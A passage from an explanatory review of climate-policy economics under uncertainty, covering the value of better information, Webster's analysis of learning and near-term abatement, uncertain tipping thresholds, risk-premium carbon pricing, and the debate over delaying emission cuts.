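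Nordhaus and Popp's yearly figure should be compared with the $0.6 trillion lost through ten years of delay, or about $60 billion a year, rather than with Hope's total. That yearly loss is 30 to 60 times Nordhaus and Popp's range, far below the factor of several thousand between the headline numbers.

Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing*, objected that Hope had not considered how scientists would do the learning. They estimated the value of better calibrating the satellites that measure how much sunlight clouds reflect. The response of low clouds to warming is the main source of uncertainty about climate sensitivity.

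In their model, the uncertainty in a measured trend comes from natural variation, calibration error and gaps in orbital coverage, and its variance falls with the cube of the length of the record. With their figures, the three sources total about 0.56 for the improved system and 10.3 for the existing one, so the existing system needs about 2.6 times as many years to reach the same certainty. No instrument can remove the natural variation, so the date when certainty is reached can't be fixed in advance.

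In this model, society emits as usual until measurements show, with 95 per cent confidence, that cloud reflection is changing faster than a trigger value. It then switches to one of three lower emissions paths. The value of the improved satellites is the extra benefit, net of abatement costs, of switching earlier. This came to $38.8 trillion at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $19.9 trillion at 3 per cent and $2 trillion at 5 per cent.

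Cooke and colleagues also calculated the loss from launching the satellites in 2025 instead of 2020. Dividing that loss by five gives a yearly value that can be compared with the others.

| Estimate | Discount rate | Total value | Value of one year's advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus and Popp | As in PRICE | – | $1–2 billion |
| Hope | As in PAGE09 | $10.3 trillion | about $60 billion |
| Cooke and colleagues | 5% | $2.0 trillion | about $76 billion |
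| Cooke and colleagues | 3% | $19.9 trillion | about $580 billion |
| Cooke and colleagues | 2.5% | $38.8 trillion | about $1,000 billion |

The three studies use dollars of different years, and the world economy grew between them, but these differences explain only a small part of the gap.

The discount rate explains much more. Cutting it from 5 to 2.5 per cent multiplies the satellites' value by nearly twenty, and Cooke and colleagues found that no other assumption mattered as much.

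Larger damage estimates also raise the value of information more than proportionally. With DICE's cost curve, multiplying all harm by ten multiplies the value of information by roughly 34, as long as the best policy stops short of eliminating emissions. Each misjudged tonne then causes a larger loss, and planners can misjudge more tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Reconciling the science, economics and policy of climate sensitivity* reported a PAGE09 calculation by Hope that put the social cost of carbon at about $100 a tonne, far above the 1990s prices.

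Much of the remaining difference comes from the policy in place before the news arrives. Nordhaus and Popp's planners already hedge, so news leads them only to adjust their policy. In the satellite study, society does nothing until it has proof, so the entire change of policy counts toward the value of the proof. This is close to the case in which Peck and Teisberg found a thousandfold difference.

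### Information that nobody acts on

All these researchers accept that, by definition, information is worth nothing if nobody acts on it. Hope's $10 trillion estimate depends on governments adjusting emissions when the information arrives, and Cooke and colleagues describe their trigger as a tool for measuring value, not a prediction of how societies will behave.

But information can be worth more when policy is poor. In the worked example, learning the truth before acting is worth 6.7 to planners who would otherwise hedge, 10 to those who would wait, and 20 to those who would act as though the danger were certain. It is worth nothing to planners who would ignore it. Information is therefore worth most to people who would otherwise choose badly but will change their minds.

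Acting on information in the wrong way can be worse than ignoring it. Cooke and colleagues report an earlier calculation in which a measured temperature trend triggers the strictest of the three emissions paths. At a 5 per cent discount rate, better satellites then produce a net loss of $1.2 trillion, because they lead to earlier adoption of a policy that costs more than it saves.

The objection matters most for the small estimates. If governments had only a one-in-ten chance of responding, Hope's figure would fall to about $1 trillion, still far more than the world spends on climate science. Nordhaus and Popp's would fall to between $100 million and $200 million a year, and research budgets would be hard to justify on these grounds alone.

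The large estimates also have a weakness, because the satellite study assumes that governments ignore a risk while it is uncertain and respond fully once it is proven. A government that sincerely wanted to wait for the science, as the Bush administration said it did, would behave this way, but it could wait a long time. If climate sensitivity is a little above 4 degrees, Cooke and colleagues' trigger comes around 2040 with the improved satellites and in the 2070s with the existing ones. If sensitivity is below about 3.2 degrees, which they give a 57 per cent chance, the trigger never comes.

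## Webster on whether expected learning changes today's choice

In 2000 Mort Webster, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed that the prospect of better information is not in itself a reason to cut emissions less in the meantime, though governments that postpone cuts until the science is clearer usually assume it is. Manne, Yohe and others had compared planners who learn the truth in a later year with planners who know it from the start. Webster instead compared planners who expect to learn before their next decision with planners who expect to stay just as uncertain, and asked whether their first steps should differ.

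### Two kinds of permanence

Economists already had two opposing theories about this. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied projects that destroy something irreplaceable. A developer who floods a valley today can't save it after learning that it was worth more than the electricity. Anyone who expects to learn the valley's worth should therefore be more reluctant to build than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest. Emissions are similarly hard to reverse, so on this theory the prospect of learning is a reason to emit less now.

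Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gave equal attention to the permanence of the investment. A power company that installs scrubbers cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to matter little. In Pindyck's model, the social cost of pollution changes unpredictably from year to year, and the government can pay a fixed sum at any time to end emissions for good. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should pay once the expected harm avoided equals that sum. Pindyck showed that it should wait until the expected harm avoided is γ/(γ − 1) times the sum, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the harm becomes less predictable. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, no expected trend in the harm and a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year, γ is 2, so the expected harm avoided must be twice the sum.

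Waiting does well in this model because adopting the policy commits society to all its future spending, while another month's delay adds only a month's emissions. In one simulation, a polluter emits 300,000 tons a year. Without uncertainty, the best policy immediately cuts this to about 70,000 tons, and the first cut shrinks as uncertainty grows. Pindyck conceded that treating every cost as sunk may be extreme. A government that can repeal a carbon tax commits itself to less, and Kolstad (1996) suggested in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* that a temporary tax might be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility.

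Larry Epstein had shown in 1980 that either effect can be the larger one. Expecting to learn reduces an irreversible activity if its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) follows a concave curve as the activity grows, and increases it if the curve is convex. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, then found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither condition, so economists could not use the theorem to tell which way learning shifts climate policy. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper, argued that economists can apply the theorem more widely than this suggests. Epstein had also left open when learning makes no difference, and Webster answered that question.

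### Webster's proposition

Call today's emissions x₁ and the next period's emissions x₂, and let θ stand for the severity of climate damage. Planners bear a cost C₁ now and a cost C₂ later, and each includes both the expense of cutting emissions and the damage. They solve the problem backwards, finding the best x₂ for any given x₁ before they choose x₁. Suppose that the later cost splits into two separate parts:

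C₂ = A(x₂, θ) + B(x₁, θ).

B is the continuing harm from today's emissions. Nothing in A depends on x₁, so the best x₂ is the same whatever planners do today. Planners who have learned θ by the time they choose x₂ can pick the best x₂ for the true θ. Those who have not must pick the single x₂ that does best on average, so they expect a higher value of A. But this gap is the same for every x₁, so it does not affect which x₁ is best. Both groups therefore choose the same x₁, the one that minimises C₁ plus the expected value of B.

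Webster proved that expected learning does not alter the first step when the later cost has no cross-period interaction, or ∂²C₂/∂x₁∂x₂ = 0. A cross-period interaction is an effect of today's choice on the cost or benefit of one more unit of action later. Information can still be worth a great deal without one, because planners who have it do better later.

Choices in two periods interact if the harm per tonne of carbon dioxide rises with the amount already in the air, if power stations built today make later cuts more expensive, or if early cuts make later ones cheaper. Accumulation alone does not create an interaction. If every tonne did the same harm, today's emissions would add to later damage without making a later tonne any worse. Webster calls two periods' activities substitutes when doing more now makes doing more later costlier, as when both draw on one finite resource, and complements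 when doing more now makes later action cheaper, as with an investment.

### The two regrets

An interaction allows learning to change the first step in either direction. For example, a programme might prevent a harm of 40 if a danger is real. It would cost 30 if society begins from nothing and 10 if it has already made an early start. Planners decide on the early start now and on the programme later. The table gives the expected cost of each choice for two sets of odds and prices.

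| | No start, never learn | Early start, never learn | No start, learn later | Early start, learn later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of danger, start costs 4 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 70% chance of danger, start costs 16 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 23 |

When the danger is unlikely and an early start is cheap, planners who will never learn whether the danger is real do best to accept the risk without starting early. Planners who expect to learn do better to start early, because they will run the programme if the danger proves real, and that makes the early start worth its cost. When the danger is likely and an early start is expensive, planners who will never learn do best to start early and then run the programme, which costs 26 in total, against 28 for accepting the risk. Planners who expect to learn do better to hold off, because there is a 30 per cent chance that they won't need the programme.

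Webster explains the direction of learning's effect by comparing the average regret from each mistake. Planners who skip the cheap start and then find that the danger is real lose 16, which averages 4.8 at a 30 per cent chance. Planners who pay for it and find no danger lose 4, which averages 2.8 at a 70 per cent chance. Doing too little therefore causes the larger regret, and Webster calls this the precautionary case. For the expensive start, the averages are reversed, so doing too much causes the larger regret, and Webster calls this the sunk cost case. If the average regrets are equal, learning has no effect on the first step even though the interaction exists.

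Beliefs about damage can shift this balance. People who expect mild damage but allow a small chance of severe damage have more to fear from bad news, so expecting to learn should make them cut emissions more today. People who expect severe damage but allow a small chance of mild damage have more to fear from wasting money, so expecting to learn should make them cut less. Webster's equations also include both older theories as special cases. Expecting to learn lowers emissions today if damage is the only cost, as Arrow and Fisher found, and raises them if the expense of cutting is the only cost, as in Pindyck's earlier work on investment.

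### The experiment with the MIT model

To see how large the effect might be, Webster used the MIT Integrated Global System Model, which joins a twelve-region model of production and trade to a simplified model of the atmosphere and ocean. The full model was too slow for the very many runs the problem needed, so Webster fitted simpler equations that matched it to within about 1 per cent. The damage function came from Nordhaus.

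The decision-maker in the experiment represents the industrialised countries that would limit emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Emissions elsewhere grow without restriction throughout the century. The decision-maker minimises the present value of lost consumption from emissions cuts and climate damage, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. It first sets a ceiling on emissions growth for 2010 to 2019, ranging from zero, with the full Kyoto target met in 2010, to 1.4 per cent a year, which amounts to no control. It chooses again for 2020 to 2100, from a fall of 0.8 per cent a year to unrestricted growth of 1.2 per cent a year.

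Three quantities are uncertain, each with an 80 per cent chance of a mild value and a 20 per cent chance of a bad one. Climate sensitivity is either 2.5 or 4.5 degrees. The mixing that carries heat and carbon into the deep ocean is either fast or five times slower. The share of output that warming destroys is either low or eight times as large. Planners who learn find out before 2020 which of the eight possible combinations is true.

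Learning changed the second decision in most of these worlds. As of 2000, there was an 80 per cent chance that planners would get good news and then emit more than planners who had learned nothing, a 14 per cent chance that they would emit less, and a 6 per cent chance that they would emit the same. But the best first decision, for 2010 to 2019, was no control, with or without learning.

Webster tried hard to find exceptions to this result. Even with high damage certain and the other odds unchanged, the best first step was still no control. Lengthening the first period to forty years, fixing the ocean's uptake at a very slow rate and varying the discount rate from 0 to 10 per cent almost never made planners who expected to learn choose differently from planners who did not. Planners who expected to learn did cut emissions more in one case, when Webster set the chances of high climate sensitivity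 and slow ocean uptake at 85 per cent each and the chance of high damage between 95 and 97.5 per cent, but no expert survey supports odds like those.

In Webster's fitted equations, the best first step is a common quantity multiplied by a term that depends on whether planners will learn. That term was 0.00738 with learning and 0.00739 without, so learning changed the best first step by about one part in a thousand. The MIT model links one period's choices to the next, but these effects were tiny beside the direct costs of each period's choice. Carbon-emitting plant built before 2020 is hard to convert later, and early emissions make later ones slightly more harmful because a warmer ocean absorbs less carbon. Nordhaus's damage function adds little interaction, because damage rises almost in a straight line over the concentrations that near-term policy can influence. The model also had no threshold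 beyond which harm jumps, and policy did not affect the pace of technical progress.

Webster then added a strong interaction by letting early cuts raise the chance that later cuts would be cheap. With this induced innovation, and with the odds on climate sensitivity and ocean uptake back at their normal values, expecting to learn changed the first step over a wide range of beliefs about damage. It still made no difference if high damage was unlikely. At middling odds of high damage, planners who expected to learn cut more than those who did not, and at high odds they cut less. Webster called the device crude and offered it only as an illustration. But in later work with a version of DICE, Webster also found an extra benefit from early cuts when they make cheap abatement more likely.

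The experiment's design accounts for some of the original result. Planners could choose only among ceilings 0.2 percentage points apart, so the experiment would have missed a small shift in the best policy. The best first step was already the loosest one available, so the results could not have shown whether learning favored even less control. The zero is also weak evidence of what the whole world should have done in 2010, since only the rich countries could act, and emissions elsewhere grew for a century whatever the rich countries did.

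### Other models

Earlier modellers had also found that expected learning barely changed the first step, but Kolstad and the Ulphs explained this differently from Webster. They argued that irreversibility matters only if planners who get bad news would want to undo their earlier emissions by taking carbon out of the air, and that damage in their models was never severe enough for that. Webster replied that the models lacked interactions, and supported this by adding one without changing the damage, after which learning had an effect.

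The small effects that did appear went in different directions. According to Webster, learning led to slightly more early abatement in Nordhaus's 1994 results. In the Ulphs' model it led to less for most parameter values. Times Higher Education reported the Ulphs' work as a finding that cutting carbon dioxide would be economically damaging and that raising emissions might even be beneficial. That conclusion doesn't follow just from comparing planners who will learn with planners who won't. For example, if the best level of abatement is 10 units without learning and 9 with it, learning reduces abatement, but 9 units are still worth doing.

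Jensen and Traeger (2014), in *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty and Learning*, used a newer version of DICE to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of expected learning. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity raised the best carbon tax by about 25 per cent, but expecting to learn about it did not change the tax. Planners can therefore have good reason to take extra precautions against a danger even if their research plans don't affect how large those precautions should be.

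Ha-Duong looks like an exception because it found a substantial option value for early cuts. The study included a cost for changing course quickly, so the emissions path before 2020 affected the cost of every later cut. Under Webster's proposition, this strong interaction between periods means that learning can change the first step.

### Weighing costs against harm, or meeting a target

In 2008, Webster, Jakobovits and Norton repeated the exercise with a version of DICE that allows for uncertainty. The effect of learning depended strongly on whether planners weighed the cost of emissions cuts against climate damage or had to stay below a temperature limit.

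To see why this matters, suppose that planners in the example of the ten units of precaution may leave some units undone, and that if the danger is real they incur a penalty of k times the square of the shortfall. Each early unit reduces the benefit of one more later unit by 2k, so k measures the strength of the interaction. If the chance of danger is one in five, the best first steps are as follows.

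| Penalty for a shortfall (k) | First step if planners will learn | First step if they never learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.00 |
| No shortfall allowed | 1.67 | 5.00 |

With a mild penalty, planners who expect to learn and planners who never will do almost the same thing, as in most cost-benefit models of climate. A fixed target is the extreme case, because planners who will never learn have to prepare as though the danger were certain. Expected learning is a good argument for a smaller first step here, provided planners would have met the target without learning. A government that did not intend to meet the target cannot use the argument to justify cutting less than 1.67.

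A temperature limit works the same way because each tonne emitted today leaves less room for later emissions. However, planners who could not catch up after a delay would need larger initial cuts whether or not they expected to learn.

Webster, Jakobovits and Norton also dropped the assumption that planners learn the truth on a set date. Their planners revise their beliefs about climate sensitivity as they observe temperatures. Learning takes longer if it is also uncertain how fast the ocean absorbs heat, since the same temperature record can fit a sensitive climate whose ocean absorbs heat quickly or a less sensitive one whose ocean absorbs it slowly. Other measurements, such as sea level, help to tell these cases apart.

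### The joint statement of 2006

*Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the work up to that point and reported a clear consensus that the prospect of learning "does not support the postponement of emissions reductions today". The seventeen signatories included Kolstad, Alistair Ulph, Ha-Duong and Webster, whose results on learning had differed in direction.

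The agreement is strong evidence against the common argument that governments should hold back because they will know more later. Even researchers whose models favoured slightly less abatement with learning did not think this justified delay. But this is a judgement about climate change, and no theorem guarantees it for other problems. In Webster's sunk cost case and the last row of the table above, expecting to learn is a good reason to do less now.

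The statement also does not settle how much to cut. In Webster's experiment, the best first step was no control, for reasons unrelated to learning. People can still argue for waiting if they think cuts are expensive and damage is probably small, or for starting at once if they think the opposite. Webster thinks the dispute between acting and waiting has always been about these judgments of cost and damage, even when the two sides talk about the state of the science. The 2002 journal version keeps the main results, including the warning that most climate models leave out the interactions that could make learning matter.

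New findings can also lead scientists away from the truth, as they did for a time with ozone loss. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008), in *Negative learning and global environmental change*, thought the same may have happened with the West Antarctic ice sheet and with projections of population and energy use. In their simulations of climate policy, misleading findings produced mistaken decisions and large welfare losses. Planners who take a smaller first step because they expect to learn are relying on the later information to be right and to arrive in time.

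## Climate models with uncertain thresholds

A threshold is a level of warming beyond which harm jumps or cannot be undone. Thresholds are especially dangerous for planners who count on learning in time, because they may find out where one lies only by crossing it. Crossing one might cause the Amazon forest to die back or halt the ocean circulation that warms Europe. Most models of the 1990s left thresholds out, which is one reason they supported only a weak hedge. Economists who added thresholds disagreed about how much larger the hedge should be, largely because they assumed different things about what planners know before they reach one.

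### A threshold that planners know about in time

In 1991, the climate scientists Risbey, Handel and Stone criticised a study by Schlesinger and Jiang on delaying emission cuts. They wrote that the study's climate model could produce only gradual warming, while delay might bring abrupt changes sooner. Robert Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and James Hammitt tested this objection in a paper for the 1994 volume edited by Nakicenovic and colleagues.

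The study compared two policies for 1992 to 2002. The moderate policy relied on energy conservation alone, which would cut the energy used per unit of output by 30 per cent over twenty years. The aggressive policy also began replacing fossil-fuel plants. In 2002, planners would learn the climate sensitivity and the target, meaning the amount of warming at which further cuts would cost more than they were worth. They would then cut emissions just fast enough for warming to peak at the target.

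Next, the team assumed that the climate system would change abruptly when warming reached 1.5 degrees. In one case, nearly all the natural sinks for carbon dioxide filled up, so a tonne stayed in the air for 1,000 years on average instead of 230. In another, methane emissions jumped by 100 million tonnes a year. In a third, sinking polar water stopped carrying heat into the deep ocean. The table gives the cost of emission cuts in billions of dollars a year, averaged over 1992 to 2100, for a climate sensitivity of 2.5 degrees and a target of 3 degrees.

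| Abrupt change at 1.5 degrees | Moderate start | Aggressive start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 22 | 9 |
| Carbon sinks fill up | 31 | 38 | 7 |
| Methane jumps | 15 | 23 | 8 |
| Polar water stops carrying heat down | 19 | 26 | 7 |

The abrupt changes made the target more expensive to meet but barely affected the choice between the two starts. Doubling the climate sensitivity at 1.5 degrees made the aggressive start worthwhile at less strict targets than before, though the cost difference between the two starts stayed small.

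This is partly because ten years of emissions add little to the stock already in the air. The design of the test also matters, because planners knew about the threshold by 2002 and so never crossed it by accident. The calculation covered only the cost of cutting emissions and assumed that any two paths with the same peak warming did the same harm. It therefore shows what happens when a known threshold makes a target harder to reach, but is little help in judging a threshold that itself does great harm.

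Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt noted that a change in the Gulf Stream could cool Europe, and that the extra harm would justify a stricter target. With a climate sensitivity of 2.5 degrees and no abrupt change, starting with aggressive emissions cuts was the cheaper option for any warming target below 1.9 degrees. They also thought that policymakers who doubted whether scientists could predict an abrupt change should lean towards the aggressive start.

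### A threshold in an unknown place

A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether planners know where the threshold is. Suppose that somewhere within the next 3 degrees of warming, the world will suddenly and permanently lose 10 per cent of its output, and that every point in this range is equally likely. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which warms it by about 0.02 degrees, so each year's emissions have one chance in 150 of crossing the threshold. World output is roughly $100 trillion, so the loss begins at $10 trillion a year. If output grows at 2 per cent a year and planners discount at 4 per cent, the loss has a present value of

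10 / (0.04 − 0.02) = $500 trillion.

A 1 in 150 chance each year of losing $500 trillion is an expected loss of $3.3 trillion, which gives a price of $83 a tonne when divided among 40 billion tonnes. Discounting does little to reduce this because the loss would be permanent and could begin this year. If the world will eventually cross the threshold anyway, an extra tonne brings the loss forward instead of causing it, but with steady emissions the price is still $79.

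Now suppose planners know the threshold is 2 degrees away, which is about a century of emissions at the current rate. A tonne emitted today can't push warming past the threshold. It only uses up part of the remaining emissions budget. The cheapest way to stay within a fixed budget is a carbon price that rises at the discount rate. If it takes a price of $200 to stop emissions a century from now, today's price is only $4 at a 4% discount rate.

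| Threshold | Price today, per tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Known place, about a century away | $4 |
| Unknown place, sudden loss of 10% of output | $83 |
| The same, but the loss builds up evenly over a century | $36 |
| The same, but a sudden loss of 1% of output | $8 |
| The same, with 10% lost and a discount rate of 5% | $56 |

These prices would be added to the price for ordinary, gradual harm. The table also suggests why some researchers find that including an unknown threshold changes policy little. If the loss is small or slow to build up, or if the discount rate is high, most of the extra price disappears.

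Planners in this example learn about the threshold mainly when the world warms without reaching it. If the world warms by another degree and nothing happens, the threshold must lie in the remaining 2 degrees, so each further tonne is 50% riskier and the price rises to $125. If warming stops there, the world is safe in this example, because it has already passed through every lower temperature. But real ice sheets and oceans respond slowly, so the world might cross a threshold years before anyone notices.

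*Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013) describes a 2004 study by Keller, Bolker and Bradford of a possible collapse of the ocean's overturning circulation. In the study's model, planners do not know where the threshold for collapse is and learn only slowly how sensitive the climate is. The best policy in the model is a significant early cut in emissions, to avoid crossing the threshold by accident.

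Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, whose main paper on the subject appeared in 2014, also assumed an unknown threshold, and their planners learned over time. In one case they considered, crossing the threshold weakens the ocean's ability to take up carbon. Kelly and Tan report that Lemoine and Traeger found somewhat smaller effects on near-term abatement than Keller, Bolker and Bradford did. A likely reason is that a weaker sink does no direct harm. Planners who cross the threshold can cut emissions further, so they lose the cost of those cuts and of any extra warming they accept. In the 1994 study, a far more drastic failure of the sinks cost only $18 billion a year.

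Many researchers have treated a tipping point (another name for a threshold) as a shock that does all its damage at once. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024) call this unrealistic in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* because the consequences take time to develop. In 2019, Yongyang Cai and Thomas Lontzek, who developed their model with the economist Kenneth Judd, allowed for this delay and still found that tipping points significantly increased the social cost of carbon. Slower harm reduces the extra price, as in the table, but doesn't remove it.

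### Dangers that show up in the temperature record

Some dangers produce evidence before they arrive. Kelly and Tan studied one of these, the possibility that the climate sensitivity is very high. Estimates of the sensitivity have a fat upper tail, meaning that the probability of larger values falls more slowly than an exponential curve. The tail comes from feedbacks, such as melting ice exposing a darker surface that absorbs more heat. If doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.2 degrees without feedbacks, a feedback strength of f raises the warming to 1.2/(1 − f). Values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for f give 2.4, 3, 4 and 6 degrees. Because equal increases in f produce larger and larger increases in warming, ordinary uncertainty about f leaves a real chance of extreme heat.

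In Kelly and Tan's model, planners who could never learn the climate sensitivity would initially emit 38 per cent less than planners who were certain of it, and would set a carbon tax $22.94 a ton higher. Planners who updated their beliefs with each year's temperature would emit only 19 per cent less and set a tax $8.84 higher. Expecting to learn therefore reduces the hedge by at least half, whereas Webster found almost no effect. Kelly and Tan's planners learn quickly about the danger they are hedging against, which is that sensitivity is very high. If the true sensitivity is moderate, temperatures in ordinary years let them rule out values 1.5 degrees or more above their average estimate in less than a decade. Determining the sensitivity precisely takes 50 to 100 years, but by then the remaining doubt hardly affects policy.

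Planners who cut emissions too little at first can still correct the mistake. If the true sensitivity is 5 degrees, their emissions come within 1 per cent of the ideal path after 14 years, then stay slightly below it for decades to make up for the early excess.

A threshold in the ice or the ocean may not leave such a record. Kelly and Tan note that planners would learn about sea level more slowly if ice sheets varied a lot for reasons unrelated to temperature. Their result therefore supports a smaller hedge against high climate sensitivity but gives little reason for a smaller one against a hidden threshold.

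### Carbon dioxide as an asset that loses money

Investors pay more for an asset that does well when everything else does badly. Emission cuts have this property if they prevent the most harm in the scenarios where climate change has made people poorest. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019) built the EZ-Climate model around this idea in *Declining CO2 price paths*. The model treats carbon dioxide in the air as an asset with a negative expected return.

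Suppose that a tonne of emissions does $200 of harm in a bad state of the world, which has a 10 per cent chance, and $20 of harm otherwise. The expected harm is $38. If an extra dollar is worth three times as much to people in the bad state as in the good one, harm in the bad state counts for more, and the tonne should cost $65. The additional $27 is a risk premium, like the part of an insurance premium that exceeds the average claim.

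Most climate models leave little room for such a premium, because they use a single number for both people's dislike of risk and their dislike of uneven consumption over time. Future generations are likely to be richer, so a strong dislike of unevenness is a reason to do less for them now. If that number is 10 and consumption grows at 1.5 per cent a year, the discount rate exceeds 15 per cent, and a dollar of harm in 50 years counts as a tenth of a cent today. In these models, greater aversion to risk therefore pushes the carbon price towards zero. Daniel and colleagues used a formula by the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin that gives each dislike its own number, and found that greater aversion to risk then raises the carbon price.

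Planners in EZ-Climate make their first decision in 2015 and revise it at widely spaced dates over the following centuries. At each date, they learn that the climate is either more or less fragile than they thought, with equal odds. They also risk crossing a tipping point at each stage, which would cause irreversible damage. The carbon price starts high, usually rises briefly, and then falls, whereas in most other models it starts low and rises. Early cuts protect against many possible bad outcomes, and this protection is worth less as planners find out which outcome they face. The possibility of a tipping point raises early prices and lowers later ones.

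The falling price also depends on the assumption that emissions cuts become cheaper. In the base case, costs fall by 1.5 per cent a year, and faster if the world has already cut a lot. Even at 1.5 per cent a year, a given percentage cut costs 30 per cent as much after eighty years, so the price can fall a long way while abatement keeps growing.

Daniel and colleagues estimated the cost of delay by holding cuts at zero for the first period and calculating how much extra consumption people would need in those years to be as well off as under the best policy. The answer was 11 per cent of annual consumption for a five-year delay, 23 per cent for ten years and 36 per cent for fifteen. They put the total cost of a ten-year delay at about $100 trillion. In the 1994 study's main examples, the largest penalty for a moderate start was a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That study left out climate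 damage and allowed energy conservation under both policies, while EZ-Climate includes the possibility of catastrophe and compares the best policy with no policy.

Bauer and colleagues updated the approach with figures from the IPCC's sixth assessment report. They used three damage curves, since the IPCC had not settled on one, and added damage from tipping points. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the best policy was to stop all emissions immediately. At 2 per cent, it held warming in 2100 to about 1.47 degrees, or about 1.7 degrees with more pessimistic abatement costs. Warming reached 1.96 degrees at 2.5 per cent and passed 2 degrees at 3 per cent. Bauer and Wagner, in *Using financial logic to price carbon emissions*, put the resulting carbon price at less than $200 a tonne of carbon dioxide, compared with about $50 in DICE.

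Risk aversion explains less of this than one might expect from the method. When Bauer and colleagues varied their assumptions, the discount rate accounted for most of the spread in near-term prices, and risk aversion for very little. Severe damage estimates also matter, since the worst combinations in the model destroy half of world output or more. When Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023) ran the damage curves one at a time in the working-paper version, near-term prices were generally highest with the curve in which warming slows economic growth. They suggested that risk aversion might matter more if the model allowed for the chance that low-carbon technology falls short, because its planners can always solve the problem at a known price.

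### Assumed odds and attitudes to risk

Critics can reasonably say that the high prices follow from the assumptions. Nobody has measured the chance of crossing a climate threshold at 2 degrees, or how much people living in 2100 will dislike risk. Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that the initial price depends crucially on how they represent catastrophe. Their base case places a global tipping point at 6 degrees, a choice they call arbitrary at worst. They also say that no single price path is the correct one.

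Kelly and Tan discuss an extreme result from the economist Martin Weitzman, who proved that if the climate sensitivity has a fat tail and people are sufficiently averse to risk, society should pay an infinite premium to avoid the danger. Costello, Neubert, Polasky and Solow showed that the result disappears if modellers rule out temperatures above some very high limit, as physics requires. The hedge can then depend a good deal on the limit they choose.

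But the models of the 1990s rested on assumptions of the same kind. The Stanford forum's odds of one in 400 were also a judgement. A model with smooth damage assumes that the chance of a threshold is zero, and using a single number for attitudes to both risk and time is an assumption about preferences. Daniel and colleagues have some evidence for their own assumption about preferences, because the gap between the returns on shares and bonds suggests that investors dislike risk much more than the usual formula allows. It is unclear whether that evidence applies to harm a century away.

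This reply shows that the low prices are not a neutral starting point, but not that the high ones are right. The newer models are more convincing on thresholds. Almost no one who studies ice sheets or ocean currents would say an abrupt change is impossible, and in the example above even a 1 in 150 chance each year had a large effect. The high prices also depend heavily on the size of the loss and the discount rate, which are harder to settle.

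Governments that work towards a temperature limit don't have to put a price on the harm, but they don't know which limit their successors will want. In the 1994 study, the better first step depends on that limit. If the target turns out to be 3 degrees, the aggressive start costs $9 billion a year more than the moderate one. If it turns out to be 1.5 degrees, the aggressive start costs $227 billion a year and the moderate one $249 billion, a difference of $22 billion. The aggressive start is cheaper on average if the stricter target has more than a 29 per cent chance. Ha-Duong and colleagues gave their strictest concentration limit a one-in-three chance, which would be enough. Yohe, Natalia Andronova and Schlesinger returned to unknown targets in 2004 and argued that some early mitigation was worthwhile as a hedge.

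Planners who can't agree on the odds can still compare each option's largest regret, which is the most it could cost beyond the better choice. The moderate start could cost $22 billion a year more and the aggressive start at most $9 billion more, so a planner who wants to limit the worst mistake will choose the aggressive start. Lempert and Schlesinger developed a broader method, called robust decision-making. Analysts test several policies, including ones that governments would revise as evidence arrives, against a large number of possible futures. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of these futures, rather than the best one under a single set of probabilities, and examine the futures in which it fails.

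The method makes disagreement about probabilities less important, but analysts still have to choose which futures to include. If they leave out a nearby threshold, waiting will look safer than it is.

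## The dispute over early abatement and cheaper technology

Most of the climate models described so far assume that the cost of cutting emissions falls by a fixed percentage each year, whatever governments do. Planners should wait for clean technology if it becomes cheaper with time alone, but if it becomes cheaper because people buy it, waiting only delays the fall in price. Researchers argued over these two views in 1996, and economists have since built both into models and looked for evidence in patents and prices.

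### The case for cutting later

Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, compared emissions paths that would lead to a given ceiling on the concentration of carbon dioxide. In their central case, the ceiling was 550 parts per million, about twice the pre-industrial level, and emissions rose for forty years, from just under 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year to about 11 billion, before falling. They argued that such a path would be cheaper than one with immediate cuts.

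They gave four reasons for starting slowly. Power stations and buildings last for decades, so a slow start lets owners replace them when they wear out. Technology improves in the meantime. Money set aside for later cuts earns a return, so at 5 per cent a year, $31 invested in 1996 would pay for a $100 cut in 2020. Oceans and forests have longer to absorb carbon dioxide emitted early, so the same ceiling on atmospheric concentration allows more emissions in total.

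Richels and Edmonds, with Howard Gruenspecht and Wigley, tested the idea in a paper for *Climate Change*, the 1996 workshop proceedings edited by Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues. They used four energy models and a case similar to the Alliance of Small Island States' proposal for a 20 per cent cut by 2005. In their case, rich countries would return to their 1990 emissions by 2000 and cut a further 20 per cent by 2010. Meeting these limits year by year, with each region acting alone, cost rich countries 2.4 per cent of output by 2020. The team then capped each region's total emissions for 2000 to 2050 and let it choose when to emit. In all four models, some of the cuts moved to later years.

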